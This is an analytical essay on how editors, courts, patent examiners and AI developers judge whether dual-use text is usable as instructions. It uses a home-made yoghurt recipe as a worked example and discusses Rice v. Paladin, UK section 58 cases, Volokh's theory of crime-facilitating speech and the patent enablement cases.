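# Tests for when dual-use text becomes usable instructions

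## What makes a passage usable as instructions

Dual-use text is writing that serves legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause serious harm, such as microbiology textbooks, chemical safety manuals, and papers on how diseases spread. Most of this writing explains why something happens, but people worry about the parts that explain how to make it happen. Actionability is the degree to which a reader could carry out a task by following the text. Several groups have proposed tests for it because they have to make decisions about particular passages and cannot ban a whole subject.

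When a manuscript's methods section describes risky work, journal editors have to decide whether the text is usable as instructions. Courts face the same decision when someone has followed a manual to commit a crime, or when a prosecutor charges a person with possessing such a manual. AI developers face it when they choose which documents to keep out of a model's training data and when they decide how much detail the finished model may give.

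A passage's topic does not settle whether it is usable as instructions. Anthropic's published guidance for its AI model, Claude, compares two requests. In one, a user asks which common household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. In the other, the user asks for detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home. Anthropic thinks Claude can probably answer the first, since most people who send it are curious or thinking of safety, and the information is easy to find. It wants Claude to be more hesitant about the second. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an edition of the company's rules for its models, has a similar pair. A shopkeeper who asks about popular shoplifting methods should get a list without details of how to carry them out, while someone who asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting should get a refusal. OpenAI conceded that a thief could use the shopkeeper's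 answer, but judged it impractical to withhold all knowledge that could be misused.

Both companies judge requests partly by the likely motive of the person asking. An editor or a training-data filter has only the passage, so the test has to rest on the text itself. The 2025 *Model Spec* is more helpful here because it names particular kinds of detail. It barred "detailed, actionable steps" for harmful activities but allowed neutral facts on dual-use subjects. For example, the model could describe an illegal drug in general terms but could not give precise quantities, temperatures or durations. OpenAI has since replaced that edition with one organised around five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* draws much the same line for questions about violence and acknowledges that the line can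 be subtle.

### Six features and their cues

Six kinds of detail recur in rules like these and in the scoring schemes that researchers use for harmless instructions. Each needs a cue that an annotator can look for without guessing at the writer's purpose. (An annotator is a person, or an AI model standing in for one, who labels passages under written guidelines.)

- *Ordered steps*: actions in a sequence that leads to a goal. The cue is that swapping two of the actions would spoil the result.
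- *Named materials and sources*: what the reader needs and where to get it. The cue is that the reader could write a shopping list from the passage and know which shop to take it to.
- *Quantities*: how much of each material. The annotator looks for a number and a unit next to a material, or a ratio between two materials.
- *Conditions*: the temperature, time, acidity or other setting under which a step works. The cue is a value tied to something the reader does. A value in a statement about nature does not count.
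- *Troubleshooting*: advice for when the procedure goes wrong. The annotator looks for a symptom paired with a cause or a remedy.
- *Completeness*: the absence of any gap that would stop the reader from reaching the goal. The annotator walks through the passage from the first step to the last and marks each point where the reader would have to guess or look something up.

Completeness differs from features such as quantities, which an annotator can find by reading one line, because noticing a gap requires knowing what the passage should contain. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges how-to procedures written by AI models by comparing each one with a reference version from the web. The system looks for "critical failures", defined as omissions, contradictions, severe vagueness or other deviations that would prevent the reader from reaching the goal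 or make the procedure unusable as instructions. In one case, a model's recipe for glazed nuts in a slow cooker names the ingredients and has eight ordered steps, but it gives no cooking times and doesn't make clear when the lid should be on or off. In another, on selling a share of a jointly owned flat, the model left out a 30-day wait for the co-owners to respond, an omission that a reader who did not know the rule would miss.

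Chang and colleagues also found that AI models learn the look of a procedure early in training. Surface errors, such as repeated steps or the wrong number of steps, fell quickly and then levelled off, while the share of procedures without a critical failure kept rising. Numbered lines are therefore weak evidence that anyone could follow a text. Some of the failures the researchers catalogued were wrong values, which a checklist of features will not catch, because an annotator who ticks "quantities" records only that a number is present, not whether it is correct.

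Most existing measures of actionability come from fields where the goal is to increase it. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) describes several, including the Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool, which health workers can use to check whether patients will understand a leaflet and be able to act on it. People who screen dual-use text make the same kind of measurement, but for them a low score is the better result.

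### Yoghurt in five versions

Home-made yoghurt is a convenient test case because making it is a biological procedure with a living culture and a few numbers that matter. American university extension services, which give practical advice to the public, have also published careful instructions for it. The five versions below condense two fact sheets, Bauer and Bunning's *Making and Understanding Yogurt* (2024) and Nummer's *Fermenting Yogurt at Home* (2002).

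1. *The explanation.* "Bacteria turn lactose, the sugar in milk, into lactic acid. Once the acid has brought the pH down to about 4.6, the milk proteins coagulate and the liquid sets."
2. *The outline.* "Heat some pasteurised milk and let it cool. Stir in a little plain supermarket yoghurt with live cultures. Keep the mixture warm until it sets, then refrigerate it."
3. *The recipe.* "Heat 1 quart (about a litre) of pasteurised milk to 185°F (85°C) and hold it there for 10 minutes. Stand the pan in ice water until the milk cools to 115°F (46°C). Whisk ¼ cup of plain supermarket yoghurt with live cultures into a cup of the milk, and stir this back into the pan. Pour into clean jars, cover, and keep at 110°F (43°C), give or take 5°F, for 4 to 12 hours until firm. Refrigerate at 40°F (4°C) or below."
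4. *The recipe with fault-finding.* The same recipe, followed by: "If the yoghurt does not set, the starter was old, or it went into milk that was too hot, or the jars got too warm or too cold. Try fresh starter and use a thermometer. If a lot of whey collects on top, the jars stood too long or somebody moved them."
5. *The lone temperature.* "The milk must be no hotter than 115°F (46°C) when the starter goes in."

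The table scores them for a novice with an ordinary kitchen.

| Version | Ordered steps | Materials and sources | Quantities | Conditions | Trouble-shooting | Complete-ness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | no | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Outline | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | 2 |
| Recipe | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 5 |
| Recipe with fault-finding | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 6 |
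| Lone temperature | no | no | no | yes | no | no | 1 |

A couple of these cells are arguable. The explanation contains a number, pH 4.6, and a hurried annotator might tick "conditions" for it. The score is "no" because the number describes what happens to the milk and doesn't tell the reader to do anything. In the outline, "until it sets" gives the cook an end-point but no value, and someone could defend a "yes" there. It is a little worrying that two careful people could disagree even about an example as simple as yoghurt.

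### Three ways to combine the features

The simplest way to turn the six answers into a decision is to count. Counting puts the recipe with fault-finding first, followed by the recipe, the outline, the lone temperature and the explanation. Most people would probably give the same order if asked to rank the texts by how much they look like instructions.

A stricter rule would require all six features. Only the recipe with troubleshooting advice would pass. The explanation would fail, and so would the plain recipe, even though a beginner could make yoghurt from it and might never need the troubleshooting advice.

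The opposite approach is to let one decisive feature suffice. Suppose that feature is the highest temperature at which the starter can safely go into the milk. Both recipes pass, and so does the single sentence that gives only this temperature and scored one out of six, but the outline fails. The outline therefore ranks above that sentence when features are counted, below it when the decisive feature suffices, and level with it when all six features are necessary, because then both fail.

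The case for the decisive-feature rule is that people seldom start from nothing. Many cooks already know the basic steps for making yogurt but may not know why their last batch stayed liquid. Nummer's troubleshooting list includes a likely reason, which is that starter can die if it is added to milk above 115°F. That temperature alone is more useful to such a cook than another copy of the basic steps.

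An annotator has to know the subject to tell which details are decisive, because the presence of a number does not show that it matters. Sound yoghurt recipes, for example, disagree on many of their numbers. UC ANR (2025), the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division, heats the milk to 180°F, Bauer and Bunning hold it at 185°F, and Nummer heats it to 200°F. Nummer incubates it for about 4 to 7 hours, Bauer and Bunning for 4 to 12, and Illinois Extension (2024) for 6 to 10. But these three all give 115°F as the upper limit for incubation. A cook can be 20 degrees off in the first heating and still get yoghurt, whereas adding the starter to milk that is 20 degrees too hot may ruin the batch.

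Versions of all three rules are in use. Chang and colleagues in effect require everything the goal needs, since one critical failure can ruin a procedure, and the plain yoghurt recipe would pass under their definition. That seems a better form of the strict rule than requiring all six features. OpenAI leans towards the decisive-feature rule in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), which singles out detailed step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory troubleshooting as the parts that can be risky in the wrong hands. OpenAI thus gives troubleshooting more weight than Chang and colleagues do, since the plain recipe passes their test without it.

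A graded scale is more refined than a simple count. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, rates each review comment from 1 to 5 according to whether it states an action openly or only implies one, and whether the detail is concrete or vague. An open but vague instruction earns a 3, and an implied action with concrete detail earns a 4. On that scale, the yoghurt outline would score 3 and the lone temperature arguably 4, which reverses their order under the simple count. The designers had in mind authors who want to improve a paper, but their reasoning also applies here, because a reader can usually work out what a concrete statement implies but cannot fill in the detail missing from a vague command.

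Other researchers ask for a yes or no. *SCRIBE* (Fawzi, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to mark whether answers to students' questions gave concrete advice. A grade preserves more information, but an editor still has to print or cut the passage, and a filter has to keep or drop the document, so somebody must choose the score at which text counts as usable.

### The reference reader

The scores above assumed a novice. *The TripleA Principle* (2026), a paper on how to organise scientific knowledge so that people and machines can use it, describes actionability as a spectrum that depends partly on what kind of agent is reading. Any test of actionability checks whether a reference reader with an assumed level of skill could follow the text, but often nobody specifies who that reader is.

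A novice cannot rely on the outline alone without knowing how hot to make the milk, how much yoghurt to add, or what "warm" means. A dairy technician knows all of this from work and has the equipment. For the technician, the same outline still gives no quantities or conditions, but completeness changes from "no" to "yes", which raises the total from two to three. The outline still lacks the decisive temperature and still fails if all six features are necessary, even though the technician could make yoghurt from it without looking anything up.

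Even the explanation is more useful to the technician, who can use a pH meter to aim for 4.6. Nummer also reports readings from a test kitchen, where the yoghurt reached pH 4.7 after about four hours, 4.6 after five and 4.5 after six, and was firm at six. A technician could check a batch against those figures, while a novice without a meter would have to go by the clock. Readers also differ in vocabulary. Illinois Extension explains "inoculate" and "incubate" for its lay audience, and a beginner could get lost at the third step of a recipe that didn't explain them. The technician also has some tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Constant stirring, for example, did not keep the milk in Nummer's test kitchen from scorching slightly.

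If yoghurt were dangerous, the outline would not necessarily be more dangerous in expert hands, because the technician could have made yoghurt without it. Uplift is how much a text or an AI model raises a person's ability to do a task above what other available sources allow, and the outline gives the technician almost none. A text can be highly actionable for a reader and still give them little uplift, because the readers best able to use a sketchy text often need it least.

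OpenAI's reference reader in its 2025 post on biology is a novice: the capability level that concerns it is one at which a model could give meaningful help to "novice actors with basic relevant training". Its policy is that models should give the general public high-level insights that support an expert's understanding but withhold the detail a novice would need for misuse. This makes sense only if experts can fill the gaps and novices cannot. OpenAI mentions highly skilled actors as a second concern, but the policy offers less protection against them because they can supply the missing detail.

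### Recall, precision and agreement

Comparing tests properly requires counting their mistakes. Recall is the share of hazardous items that a test catches, and precision is the share of the items it catches that are hazardous. If yoghurt were the hazard and the aim were to catch every passage from which a novice could make it, two of the five versions would count as hazardous, the recipe and the recipe with fault-finding.

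| Rule | Versions it catches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two features | outline, both recipes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| At least five features | both recipes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| All six features | recipe with fault-finding | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Decisive temperature | both recipes, lone temperature | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The perfect score for "at least five" means very little, because anyone can pick a threshold that works after seeing the totals. The score also depends on using the novice as the reference reader. With the technician instead, the outline becomes a third usable passage, and the rule identifies only two of the three.

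High precision is harder to maintain when hazardous text is rare, as it presumably is in the enormous collections that AI developers filter. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 100 hazardous ones, and a test catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The test flags 99 hazardous documents and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is roughly 1%. A developer who deletes everything it flags loses about a hundred harmless documents for each hazardous one removed.

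Both measures depend on knowing which passages are hazardous. In practice, annotators decide this, and they may disagree, so researchers also report how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleadingly high because two people who usually say "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when two annotators agree only as often as chance would predict.

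Suppose two annotators label the same 100 passages as usable or not. They agree that 20 are usable and 60 are not. They split on the other 20, with each saying yes to 10 that the other rejects.

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First annotator: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 passages, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each says yes 30% of the time. If they were labelling at random at those rates, both would say yes with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both would say no with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

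kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

Kappa also depends on how rare yes answers are. If the 20 evenly split passages stay the same, but the annotators both say yes to only 5 and both say no to 75, they still agree 80% of the time. But each says yes to only 15 passages, so chance agreement rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to about 0.22.

Fawzi and colleagues had two experts sort 75 student questions by the kind of feedback the student wanted, and described the resulting kappa of 0.67 as substantial agreement. Chang and colleagues had three annotators judge whether how-to procedures contained a critical failure, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can handle more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.593, although each annotator agreed with the others 84.7% to 88.5% of the time. A reader who saw only the percentages would think the question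 much easier than it is.

Disagreement between annotators also limits what anyone can learn about a filter. In the worked example, if the first annotator's 30 yeses count as the truth, the second annotator finds 20 of them and adds 10 others, for recall and precision of 67% each. A filter that copied the second annotator perfectly would get the same scores, and a developer could not tell from them whether the filter was missing a third of the hazardous passages or two sensible people had drawn the line in different places.

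## Courts on instruction manuals and terrorist information

Unlike an annotator who sees only a passage, judges can hear evidence about why someone published a text, how the publisher sold it and what a reader did with it. The Fourth Circuit drew on all of this in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), the best-known American decision on an instruction manual, so it is hard to tell how much the text mattered by itself.

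### A manual for contract killers

In January 1992 James Perry ordered a manual for contract killers from Paladin Press, a mail-order publisher that sold about 13,000 copies of it. In March 1993 he murdered Mildred Horn, her son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Horn's former husband had plotted with Perry to kill her and Trevor. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

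A district judge threw the case out, relying on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects people who advocate breaking the law, unless they aim to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The judge reasoned that Paladin's book taught people how to carry out a contract killing but did not incite anyone to do so. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, thought this misread *Brandenburg*, which protects "mere abstract teaching" that violence is morally right or necessary. The word "abstract" keeps the rule from also protecting lessons in technique.

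The court contrasted an argument for violence with instruction in how to commit it. This distinction is similar to the one between explaining and instructing, but not quite the same, because a neutral explanation of how something works is neither an argument for violence nor instruction in committing it. Most dual-use text is neutral explanation.

*United States v. Freeman* (1985), a tax case that the court relied on, comes closer. The defendant had spoken at tax-protest seminars, and another appeals court reviewed the charges against him. It held that the trial judge should have told the jury about the free-speech defence for the charges where he had arguably just complained about the tax laws in general terms, but did not need to for those where he had helped people prepare false returns.

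The Fourth Circuit went through Paladin's manual chapter by chapter and found it so detailed that the instructor might as well have been "literally present" at the crime. Of the six features, the judges relied mostly on ordered steps, named materials and completeness, since the book covered everything from planning a murder to concealing it. They also gave weight to sources, noting that one early chapter with little explicit method told readers where to look for more. The passages they quoted include numbers, but their reasoning does not depend on a quantity or a condition. They did not ask whether the instructions were correct, presumably because Perry's crimes had made the question seem pointless.

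The only troubleshooting in the case was an unusual kind, reassurance in the manual for readers who might lose their nerve. The judges thought a jury could find that this had encouraged Perry. That helped the families because in Maryland a person can be liable for encouraging a wrong as well as for assisting it.

People who score texts for actionability seldom have evidence like Perry's use of the book. Paladin conceded that he had followed a number of the book's instructions and that selling him the book had assisted him. The court added that, even without the concession, a jury could find that the book had helped him because his methods matched it so closely. The match is good evidence that he followed the text but weaker evidence of uplift, because it doesn't show how much harder the murders would have been without the book.

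### How much turned on the publisher's intent

Paladin also conceded, solely for its motion for summary judgment (a request to decide the case without a trial), that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murder for hire. The two sides had agreed to argue only about whether the First Amendment was a complete defence, so Paladin was in effect relying on the Constitution to protect it whatever its intent. It later explained that it had "intended" this only in the sense of knowing that criminals would be among the buyers, but the Fourth Circuit refused to let it rewrite the agreement. *Free Speech Takes a Hit*, a *Reason* magazine article critical of the ruling, described the concession in this weaker sense and suggested that it had helped the judges who ruled against Paladin.

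The judges insisted that the families could have gone to trial without it. They listed four grounds on which a jury could infer intent, at least when taken together:

- The book declared itself to be an instruction manual for murder.
- It promoted murder as well as describing it.
- Paladin's marketing appealed to criminals.
- The book had no genuine lawful use.

Of these, only marketing requires evidence from outside the book, so the court inferred the publisher's intent largely from the book itself. It gave no weight to the disclaimers that the book was for information or academic study only.

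But the court relied on the concession again when it answered the news organisations that had supported Paladin, which feared that broadcasters and publishers would be liable whenever someone copied a crime. It said that evidence of intent like Paladin's would exist only in "the rarest case", and that news reporting could never create this kind of liability, "no matter how explicit" the report. For manuals on activities that are lawful, or lawful in some circumstances, it assumed that a publisher's knowledge of possible misuse would not be enough. Under *Rice*, then, detail alone cannot make a publisher liable. It seems doubtful that a publisher who had conceded nothing and written in a drier style would have lost.

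The court decided only that the case could go to trial. The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal in April 1998, as SPLC's *Murder By the Book* reported.

### The federal law on teaching bomb-making

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted the recipe for a similar bomb on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online*. Congress then asked the Justice Department to study the law on bomb-making information. In its 1997 report, which the Fourth Circuit quoted at length in *Rice*, the department concluded that the First Amendment would seriously constrain an indiscriminate ban on such information. It saw much less difficulty in punishing people who supply the information as part of a crime.

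The resulting statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), follows that advice. It forbids teaching people to make or use explosives, or distributing information on how to do so, if the teacher or distributor either intends the information to help someone commit a federal crime of violence or knows that the particular person receiving it plans to use it for one.

Under the statute, the text only has to be information "pertaining to" the manufacture or use of an explosive. A vague paragraph with none of the six features could qualify if its distributor had the necessary intent, while a complete procedure would fall outside the statute if its publisher had neither the intent nor the knowledge. Eugene Volokh's *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) cites a website operator who pleaded guilty under the intent provision in 2002, so no jury decided how usable the information was.

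### Section 58 and practical assistance

In British law, the first test is what kind of information a document contains. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence.

The Court of Appeal's *K v R* (2008), usually known as *R v K*, concerned a man charged with possessing three texts: a terrorist training manual, a work on organising and training jihadist movements, and one arguing that Muslims had a duty to work for an Islamic state. His lawyers said that section 58 was too vague for anyone to know what they could lawfully keep, and that Parliament had never meant it to cover theology or propaganda.

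The prosecution's answers did not help its case. Its lawyer said possessing a document could be illegal because of what the owner planned to do with it. On that view, section 58 would cover a London street atlas if the owner meant to give it to a terrorist who needed directions to the target. He also said section 58 covered a document that merely urged people to commit terrorism.

The court rejected both claims. It held that a document falls within section 58 only if it is likely to give "practical assistance" to a person committing or preparing a terrorist act. To explain why section 58 excludes encouragement, the judges compared the section with the Terrorism Act 2006, which bans the circulation of terrorist publications. The 2006 Act treats material that encourages terrorism separately from material that is useful for committing it, and section 58 mentions only usefulness. So a text that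 might persuade someone to become a terrorist, but would not help them carry out an attack, falls under other laws rather than section 58.

The distinction affected the outcome of *R v Malik*, decided four months later. The Court of Appeal found Malik's section 58 conviction unsafe because, according to LCCSA's *R v Samina Hussain Malik* (2008), it was uncertain whether the jury had convicted her on material within the section. In *Rice*, by contrast, the manual's encouragement counted against the publisher both as a form of help to the killer and as evidence of intent.

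Section 58 does not cover everyday information. The court said that the information must by its nature raise a reasonable suspicion that someone intends to use it for terrorism, so that it "calls for an explanation". Prosecutors can use outside evidence to explain what a document is, for example by showing what a coded message means, but not to turn an innocent-looking document into a criminal one. A street atlas or railway timetable is therefore lawful under section 58, whatever its owner is planning.

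Police may sometimes treat harmless photographs as covered by section 58. Garden Court North Chambers' *Criminal Law Update, series 1*, a note by a group of barristers, describes how police stopped an Austrian tourist from photographing London buses. The barristers weren't sure what power the police thought they had, but suggested section 58 as one possibility because it covers photographs. They pointed out that tourist kiosks sell postcards of the same buses.

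The drawback of excluding everyday information is that a plotter who already has a weapon may lack only a train's arrival time. *R v K* in effect rejects the decisive-feature rule when the decisive feature is an ordinary fact. Prosecutors may still be able to use section 57 of the same Act, which covers articles held in circumstances that suggest a terrorist purpose.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, returned to section 58 in *R v G; R v J* (2009). G, a prisoner with schizophrenia, said he had collected the information to "wind up" prison officers. The lower courts had felt bound by a part of *R v K* under which any purpose other than terrorism, even a criminal one, was a reasonable excuse. Mental Health Law Online's *R v G; R v J* reports that the Lords disagreed and held that an excuse must be objectively reasonable. Neither G's wish to annoy the guards nor his illness met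 that test, and wanting the information for a bank robbery would not meet it either.

The Lords also held that prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew he had the document, controlled it and was aware of the kind of information in it, but do not have to prove a terrorist purpose. They kept the practical-assistance test, and the Law Gazette summarises their version as requiring that the information be designed, by its nature, to give practical assistance in terrorism. If a document meets that test, its other uses make no difference.

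The "practical assistance" test describes an effect on a user and leaves the jury to decide which features of a text produce it. The test also doesn't specify the user's skill, whereas patent law uses the standard of a skilled reader. It is therefore unclear whether a sketchy outline provides "practical assistance" if it would help a trained bomb-maker but baffle everyone else.

### Volokh's alternative to intent

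Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, argues that courts have treated many versions of one problem, crime-facilitating speech, as if they were unrelated. He uses the term for speech that gives people information that makes it easier to commit crimes or do other harm. Manuals are only a small part of this category, and his other examples include thrillers with realistic crimes, descriptions of software security flaws, the names of witnesses and the sailing dates of troopships.

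Many of these would score low on the six features. A witness's name and address contain no steps, quantities or conditions, yet they may be all that a violent defendant needs. The troopship timetable is hardly a set of instructions either, but it can be dangerous enough to restrict. Volokh cites a 1931 Supreme Court opinion which suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from printing it.

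Volokh assesses how much a text helps criminals by looking at how detailed it is, whether the information is obvious, and whether people could easily get it elsewhere. The last two are close to what this field now calls uplift. Some criminal laws already use similar tests. Of six US jurisdictions that define a crime of "criminal facilitation", three require the help to be "substantial", and under North Dakota's statute one factor is whether the same goods or services are readily and lawfully available from others. Volokh thinks any restriction would need some line of this kind, but he concedes that it would be vague because people disagree about what is general or obvious.

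He uses the same reasoning to play down a famous American case about a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. He argues that only advanced countries have the industry to build the bomb, and that they probably have scientists who could work out the design without the article.

Volokh would allow the government to restrict speech that substantially helps criminals if it meets one of three conditions:

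- The speaker gives it to a few people and knows that they are likely to use it for a crime.
- It has virtually no lawful use, as with a published list of passwords.
- It could lead to extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack that kills tens of thousands of people.

He is confident only about the condition on speech to a few known criminals. He worries that judges will stretch the other conditions to cover valuable speech, and he accepts that a ban based on extraordinary harm would block some legitimate science. The extraordinary-harm condition leaves out the probability of an attack because he thinks courts have no good way to estimate it.

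His test does not depend on the speaker's intent, except for what the speaker knows about a small audience. His reasons are partly practical. After the lawsuit took Paladin's manual off the market, people who opposed censorship posted free copies online. A law against intentionally helping criminals would not cover those people, who had no such aim, but a killer could learn as much from their copies as from Paladin's. Courts would also have to guess at publishers' motives, and might misjudge reputable publishers.

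I find this persuasive as an account of the harm, since a publisher's bad motives don't make a text easier to follow. It is less persuasive as an account of blame, and deciding blame is much of a court's job.

Volokh also disagrees with the Fourth Circuit's view that a jury could find the manual had no genuine use except to help murderers. He thinks most of its readers were probably curious or looking for vicarious thrills, and he counts that as a lawful use. If he is right, the manual would not meet his no-lawful-use condition, and since a contract killing does not cause mass death, the government probably could not ban the manual's general publication under his test.

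Readers of the computer security blog Schneier on Security (2005) complained that Volokh's term "crime-facilitating" was loaded. The computer scientist Ed Felten replied that they should read the article first, because Volokh took free speech seriously. CITP's *Recommended Reading*, on a Princeton University blog, accepts Volokh's argument that many free-speech disputes belong to the single category of crime-facilitating speech. Fagan's separate comment on *Rice* instead weighs the manual's value as speech against its danger to society.

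The Fourth Circuit relied on *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), which denied protection to speech that is an integral part of a crime. Volokh distrusts this doctrine, and in his 2005 article he warned that treating all crime-facilitating speech as conduct could justify much broader bans. In *The 'speech integral to criminal conduct' exception*, a later Volokh Conspiracy post about a forthcoming article, he reports that the Supreme Court did not cite *Giboney* from 1991 to 2005 but had cited it six times since 2006.

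### Applying the legal tests to text alone

An annotator who wanted to use one of these tests would have to separate the criteria about the text from those about the person.

| Test | The text | The person |
|---|---|---|
| *Rice* | Detailed instruction in committing a crime | The publisher meant to assist crime |
| 842(p), intent | Pertains to making or using explosives | The distributor intends it to be used for a federal crime of violence |
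| 842(p), knowledge | The same | The distributor knows that the recipient plans such a crime |
| Section 58 | Likely to give a terrorist practical assistance | The holder knows what kind of information it is and has no reasonable excuse |

This example applies only the middle column to the five yoghurt texts, as if making yoghurt at home were the crime. The standard in 842(p) would catch all five, because they all pertain to making yoghurt. Only the two recipes are usable by a novice, so that standard has perfect recall but a precision of 2 in 5. The *Rice* standard would catch both recipes and perhaps the outline, but not the explanation or the lone temperature. Under Section 58, the recipes would qualify, and the outline and the lone temperature might, depending on how much the imagined yoghurt-maker already knew. If the annotator added Volokh's question about availability, even the recipes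 would matter little, because university extension services give them away.

Section 58 comes closest to a test that someone could apply without knowing who wrote or held the text. Judges ask whether the document offers "practical assistance" and whether it looks as though it was meant for terrorism. The second question was easy in these cases because the manuals were explicit about their purpose. A laboratory protocol can be just as detailed but look legitimate. If a court decided that such a protocol fell within section 58, a student could still explain why she had it. Once she had produced enough evidence to raise the excuse, prosecutors would have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A training-data filter that used the same wording could not take her explanation into account.

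## Patent law's test of whether a skilled reader could do it

American patent law specifies its reference reader in the statute, whereas British judges applying section 58 do not have to say how skilled the imagined terrorist is. Under 35 U.S.C. 112(a), an inventor must describe an invention clearly and exactly enough "to enable any person skilled in the art" to make and use it, where "art" means a technical field. Lawyers call this the enablement requirement. Congress has imposed some version of it since 1790 as part of a bargain in which the inventor gets a temporary monopoly and the public gets a description that other specialists can follow.

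A patent's specification describes the invention, and its claims define what the owner can stop others from making or doing. The specification must enable a skilled reader to carry out everything the claims cover, but it can leave the reader some work. According to *The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, the test since a 1916 Supreme Court case has been whether the reader would need "undue or unreasonable" experimentation. The specification does not have to enable a perfected or commercially viable product.

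### The eight Wands factors

In *In re Wands* (1988), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, had to decide how much experimentation a patent can require of a skilled reader. Jack Wands and his co-inventors had applied in 1980 to patent a test for hepatitis B. The test relied on a particular kind of antibody, a protein that binds tightly to a specific target, in this case one on the surface of the virus. Anyone who wanted to run the test first had to make suitable antibodies by fusing cells and screening the results. Of their 143 promising cell lines, the inventors analysed nine further and found that four qualified.

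The patent office's appeal board calculated a success rate of 2.8% (four out of 143) and concluded that a skilled reader would face undue experimentation. Wands calculated 44% (four out of nine). The court sided with Wands, calling it "strained and unduly harsh" to count the stored cell lines as failures. It also noted that the inventors had carried out the whole procedure three times and obtained at least one suitable antibody each time. Specialists expected to do a lot of screening, so the work was routine for them.

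The inventors' first four attempts to fuse cells produced nothing, which they attributed to not having learned the technique yet. The skill they lacked is an example of tacit knowledge. The court did not hold the failures against them, presumably because the legal test is based on a skilled reader who already has that skill. A novice with the same document would probably fail in the same way at first.

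The court weighed eight factors, which examiners still use. Only two of them correspond to any of the six features of usable instructions.

| Wands factor | Closest of the six features |
|---|---|
| Breadth of the claims | None. This sets the goal that the text has to reach. |
| Nature of the invention | None |
| State of the prior art (what the field already knew) | None. This affects how much the text can omit. |
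| Level of ordinary skill in the field | None. This is the reference reader. |
| Predictability of the field | None |
| Amount of direction the inventor gives | Ordered steps, materials and sources, quantities, conditions, troubleshooting |
| Working examples | None. These are evidence that the procedure has worked. |
| Quantity of experimentation needed | Completeness, measured by the work of filling the gaps |

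Hazard tests should probably also include predictability, which is a specialist's ability to foresee what a change will do. Courts generally treat mechanics and electronics as predictable and most chemistry and physiology as unpredictable. A missing detail is easier to supply in a predictable field, so two texts with identical gaps can differ considerably in how usable they are.

Patent law does not require a text to contain numbers. In *In re Colianni* (1977), the inventor claimed a way to mend broken bones with "sufficient" ultrasound but did not say how much was sufficient or how to choose the intensity, frequency or duration. The court upheld the rejection of the application. In *In re Bundy* (1981), the inventor gave no example doses for some new drug compounds, but the court accepted the application because the compounds acted like known ones, and a specialist could work out doses from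 those. An annotator looking for quantities would mark both texts "no", even though the court accepted the second.

The source of a material matters when the reader cannot easily get it. If a method needs unusual apparatus, the inventor must describe it adequately. If it needs a microorganism that nobody else has, a written description may not be enough, and the inventor can instead deposit a sample in a public collection. The yoghurt recipes similarly rely on shops for live cultures. If supermarkets stopped selling yoghurt with live cultures, fewer people could follow the recipes, even with the text unchanged.

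The courts have set no numerical limit on experimentation. One court decided that a study costing about $50,000 and lasting 6 to 12 months was not, by itself, undue. In software cases, four hours of a skilled programmer's time was apparently reasonable, and one to two person-years was clearly not. Examiners must weigh the evidence on all eight factors and may not reject an application based on one while ignoring the others. This rules out anything like the decisive-feature rule but leaves a lot to the examiner's judgement.

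### Amgen v. Sanofi

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amgen Inc. v. Sanofi* (2023) concerned two patents on antibodies that lower cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9. Amgen gave the amino acid sequences of 26 antibodies but claimed every antibody that binds to certain parts of PCSK9 and blocks it in the same way, which could include millions more.

Amgen argued that scientists could find the rest by following either of two methods in the specification. The first, which Amgen called the "roadmap", set out step by step the trial-and-error search that Amgen itself had used. The second, "conservative substitution", was to change part of an antibody known to work and test whether the new version worked too. A unanimous Court held that these were "little more than two research assignments". A JD Supra article quotes the Court's comparison of Amgen to someone who claims every combination that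 opens a lock with 100 tumblers, each with 20 positions, while telling others to try combinations at random.

The roadmap is hard to classify with a checklist. It had ordered steps that a specialist could have carried out, but they were steps for a search that might not find any particular antibody. The Court found the same fault in *Holland Furniture v. Perkins Glue* (1928). A company had developed a starch glue for wood veneer and claimed every starch glue that performed like animal glue. It described the starch by what it did and gave no physical or chemical properties, so anyone who wanted to use a different starch would have had to run elaborate experiments.

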